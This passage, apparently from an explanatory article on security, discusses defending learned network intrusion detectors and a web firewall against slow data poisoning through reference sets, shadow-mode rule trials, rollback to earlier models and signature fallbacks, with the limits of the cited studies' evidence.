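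Barreno and colleagues didn't test their proposal, but *WAPP* shows why the choice of examples matters. Rules with as much supporting evidence as the username rule blocked none of 108 artificial harmless values, yet the username rule blocked 28 of the 43 realistic usernames. The owner also has to update the reference set as the network changes and check the new examples as carefully as training data.

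#### Staged deployment

WAPP runs each new rule in shadow mode before enforcing it. The firewall records what the rule would have blocked while the researchers replay legitimate requests and attacks. This exposed the faulty username rule before it could lock anyone out. The researchers tested it on laboratory applications, so the test doesn't show how well shadow mode would work with real users. On a real network, a one-week trial could miss a problem with a monthly job.

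#### Returning to an earlier model

Kloft and Laskov's cap relies on returning the detector to a safe earlier state, and their mathematical bound includes this step. Their experiments measure the movement of the mean and the false-positive rate during an attack, but not how well the detector works after it returns to that state.

The owner also has to know which earlier model is safe. If slow poisoning began six weeks before anyone noticed, last week's model would be poisoned too. A model from before the attack would be clean but out of date. At the earlier rate of drift, six weeks would add about 0.7 percentage points to its false-positive rate, or 70 more false alarms for every 10,000 harmless events. Keeping several old models and testing each on the reference set would help the owner find the most recent one that still works.

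#### A simpler detector as a fallback

An owner who must switch off a learned detector can fall back on signatures, which don't depend on local training data. *WAPP* gives a rough idea of how much protection this would leave. At the recommended setting, the firewall's signature rules blocked all five standard attacks but let through 5 of 11 modified ones. The learned rules blocked those five modified attacks on both of the restricted fields where the researchers tried them, so switching off the learned rules would have let them through.

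The study measured the two layers separately and together, but it didn't test a switch from one to the other during an attack. Signatures may not prevent a flood of false alarms either, since Patton and colleagues showed that an attacker can trigger signatures with harmless packets.
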